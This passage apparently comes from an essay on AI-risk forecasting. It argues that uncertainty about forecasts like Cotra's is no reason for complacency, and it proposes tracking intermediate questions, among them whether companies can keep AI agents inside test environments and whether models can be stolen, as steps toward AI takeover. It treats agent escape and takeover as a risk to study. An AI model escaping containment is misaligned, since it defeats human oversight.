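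Hattiangadi's point counts against precise dates, but it doesn't show that the event is unlikely. Uncertainty about a forecast can mean that the danger is greater than predicted. Astral Codex Ten calls the mistake of concluding from a forecast's flaws that nothing unusual will happen the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy." Cotra's forecast was flawed, but correcting it moved the predicted date earlier.

Every prediction of doom can be defended by saying its probability is "not zero", so that defence can't by itself justify an expensive response. A prediction can deserve more weight than the others if there is evidence for the steps that lead to it. Forecasters can make dated predictions about how much AI speeds up AI research, whether companies can keep their agents inside test environments, and whether thieves can copy the models. They can build a track record on those questions, even though they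 can't have one on AI takeover.
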